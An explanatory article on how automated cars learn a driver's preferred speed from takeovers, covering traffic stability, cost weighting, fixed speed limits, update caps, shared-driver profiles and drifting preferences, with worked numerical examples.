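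In typical cases, the car slowed sharply when the driver took control. Zhong and colleagues then simulated five human-driven cars behind it, 3,000 times each with and without the takeover. The takeover disturbed the car's speed, and disturbances grew much faster from one following car to the next than in the runs without it. Human drivers tend to amplify such changes because each reacts late and brakes a little harder than the car in front. The researchers cite an estimate of one voluntary takeover every four miles, so small disturbances could add up on a busy road.

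One remedy is to drive more like the owner, but people's own car-following also destabilises traffic. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a controller to balance the two. With their weights filled in, its cost at each step is

cost = U + 0.75 · A + 0.5 · B + penalties

U is the mismatch with the driver's own style and is normally between 0 and 1. A is the car's deviation from the steady traffic speed divided by the deviation of the car ahead. B is the deviation of the car behind divided by this car's deviation. A ratio above 1 means the disturbance is growing.

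Suppose that copying the driver gives U = 0.2, A = 1.3 and B = 1.2, while smoother driving gives U = 0.5, A = 0.8 and B = 1.1. The costs are about 1.78 and 1.65, so the controller chooses the smoother style although it suits the driver less. Reaching 60 mph, the limit in the experiment, adds a penalty of 5, which no improvement in U can offset within the same step. A collision, where the gap is zero, also adds 5. A real car would need hard limits for both, since a collision is worse than a moment at 60 mph.

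In 2,000 simulations, the controller led to over 12% fewer takeovers than the one from the simulator and over 30% fewer than one fitted to real automated cars. It also disturbed the traffic behind less. But the simulated drivers decided when to take over using the same mismatch that the controller had learned to minimise, and the controller hasn't been tested with real drivers. This approach also relies on the assumption that drivers want a car that drives as they do, which many people don't want.

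### Design measures and what they cost

For speed, a fixed constraint around a learned preference can be very simple:

target speed = min(learned speed, speed limit, cornering limit)

The last two terms stay fixed however often the driver takes over. The main drawback is that the driver has to keep correcting the car wherever they want to speed. A misread speed limit is a worse problem, because the constraint then holds the car to the wrong speed. UN Regulation No. 171 permits a feature that lets the driver confirm or reject a change in the maximum speed, and a car could use a similar feature to ask the driver whether it has the wrong limit. Some drivers would abuse this feature. Feng notes in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) that people can rate a car favourably and still try to get around its refusal to speed.

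Capping each update limits the effect of a single mistaken takeover. If one takeover can change a stored speed by at most 2 km/h, a driver who wants 10 km/h more has to correct the car on five trips. Schwager and colleagues' averaging has a similar effect, but their study doesn't show whether drivers would accept slower learning in return for fewer unintended changes. The cap doesn't limit the total change, so ten 2 km/h increases would still add 20 km/h.

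Two people who share a car can undo each other's corrections. Suppose one wants to take a certain bend at 70 km/h, the other wants to take it at 50, and they drive on alternate days. If the car moves its target speed halfway to the driver's preferred speed after each drive, the target eventually alternates between 56.7 and 63.3 km/h. Each driver starts with the target left by the other, which is 13.3 km/h from their own preference. A fixed target of 60 km/h would be only 10 km/h from each driver's preference.

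Separate profiles solve this if the car recognises the driver, for instance by their phone or key. Each profile then learns from fewer takeovers, and someone who borrows a key trains the wrong profile. The commuter study supports the idea indirectly, because drivers differed considerably. But the researchers analysed each person's data separately, so the study doesn't show how one learning function would work for two people. Profiles also don't help when the same person drives differently with a sleeping child in the back.

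The car could show the driver a record of each stored change, with its place, date and cause. The simulator participants' complaints show that drivers want an explanation, but the study didn't test whether a display would satisfy them. Reading the record while driving would also take attention off the road. UN Regulation No. 171 counts a driver who looks at the instrument panel as visually disengaged, and the car has to prompt them to look back at the road after five seconds at most. A small icon is therefore better while driving, with the full list available when the car is parked. The record could also reveal where someone habitually speeds, which is sensitive data.

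The same list could have an undo button, which would restore the old value at once, without the repeated corrections that averaging requires. Pressing it would also be clearer feedback than pressing a pedal, since it can't be a reaction to traffic. For stored speeds, the software only has to keep the previous values. Reward weights are harder to undo because, in a system like Hu and colleagues', each update builds on the one before. To remove the third of ten lessons, the software would have to return to the weights it had after the second and repeat the last seven, and the car might then behave in a way the driver has never experienced. Schwager and colleagues' participants had difficulty removing accidental lessons, which shows the need for an undo button, but they didn't have one, so the study didn't test how well it would work.

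### When the driver adapts too

All these measures assume that the driver's preference stays the same while the car learns it. Feng points out that an interactive car helps produce the behaviour it observes, and that stored preferences can go out of date while the driver is also changing their expectations of the car. Feng's review mainly concerns Level 3 cars that converse with their drivers, but a car that learns from pedal presses has the same problem.

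Suppose a driver wants to go 54 km/h where the car drives at 50. With averaging, the car's speed approaches 54. But if the driver gets used to each new speed and always wants to go 4 km/h faster than the car is going, averaging keeps raising the speed.

| Corrected drives | Fixed preference | Moving preference | Moving, at most 1 km/h per update | Moving, never above 55 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
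| 0 | 50 km/h | 50 km/h | 50 km/h | 50 km/h |
| 1 | 52 km/h | 52 km/h | 51 km/h | 52 km/h |
| 2 | 53 km/h | 54 km/h | 52 km/h | 54 km/h |
| 5 | 53.9 km/h | 60 km/h | 55 km/h | 55 km/h |
| 10 | 54 km/h | 70 km/h | 60 km/h | 55 km/h |

Real drivers are unlikely to go on like this forever, but the example shows why a bound on each update can't replace a fixed limit. With only the bound, the car still learns the same driving style, just more slowly.

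A driver with a fixed preferred speed and one whose preferred speed rises with the car's make the same first correction, so the car can't tell them apart until later. It should record the speed the driver chose as well as the direction of the correction. The first driver keeps choosing 54 km/h, while the second chooses 54, then 56, then 58. The software could stop learning when it detects the second pattern. This test would need many trips, and a change in the driver's circumstances, such as a new job with an earlier start, could produce the same pattern.

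A month without takeovers is also weaker evidence of the driver's approval after a year of learning than at the start. UN Regulation No. 171 warns that the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it and the less closely they supervise it. As the car improves, takeovers therefore become rarer both because there is less to correct and because the driver is less likely to notice what remains.

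A software update can change the default driving behavior that the car's learned corrections adjust. Suppose the old version took a bend at 60 km/h and the car learned to add 4. If a new version plans 65, adding the old correction gives 69, which is 5 km/h faster than the driver prefers. Storing the preferred speed of 64 avoids this error. Reward weights can't be replaced as simply, because their effect depends on the rest of the planner. Feng recommends studies of repeated use that include changes in the car's abilities and corrections to remembered preferences.
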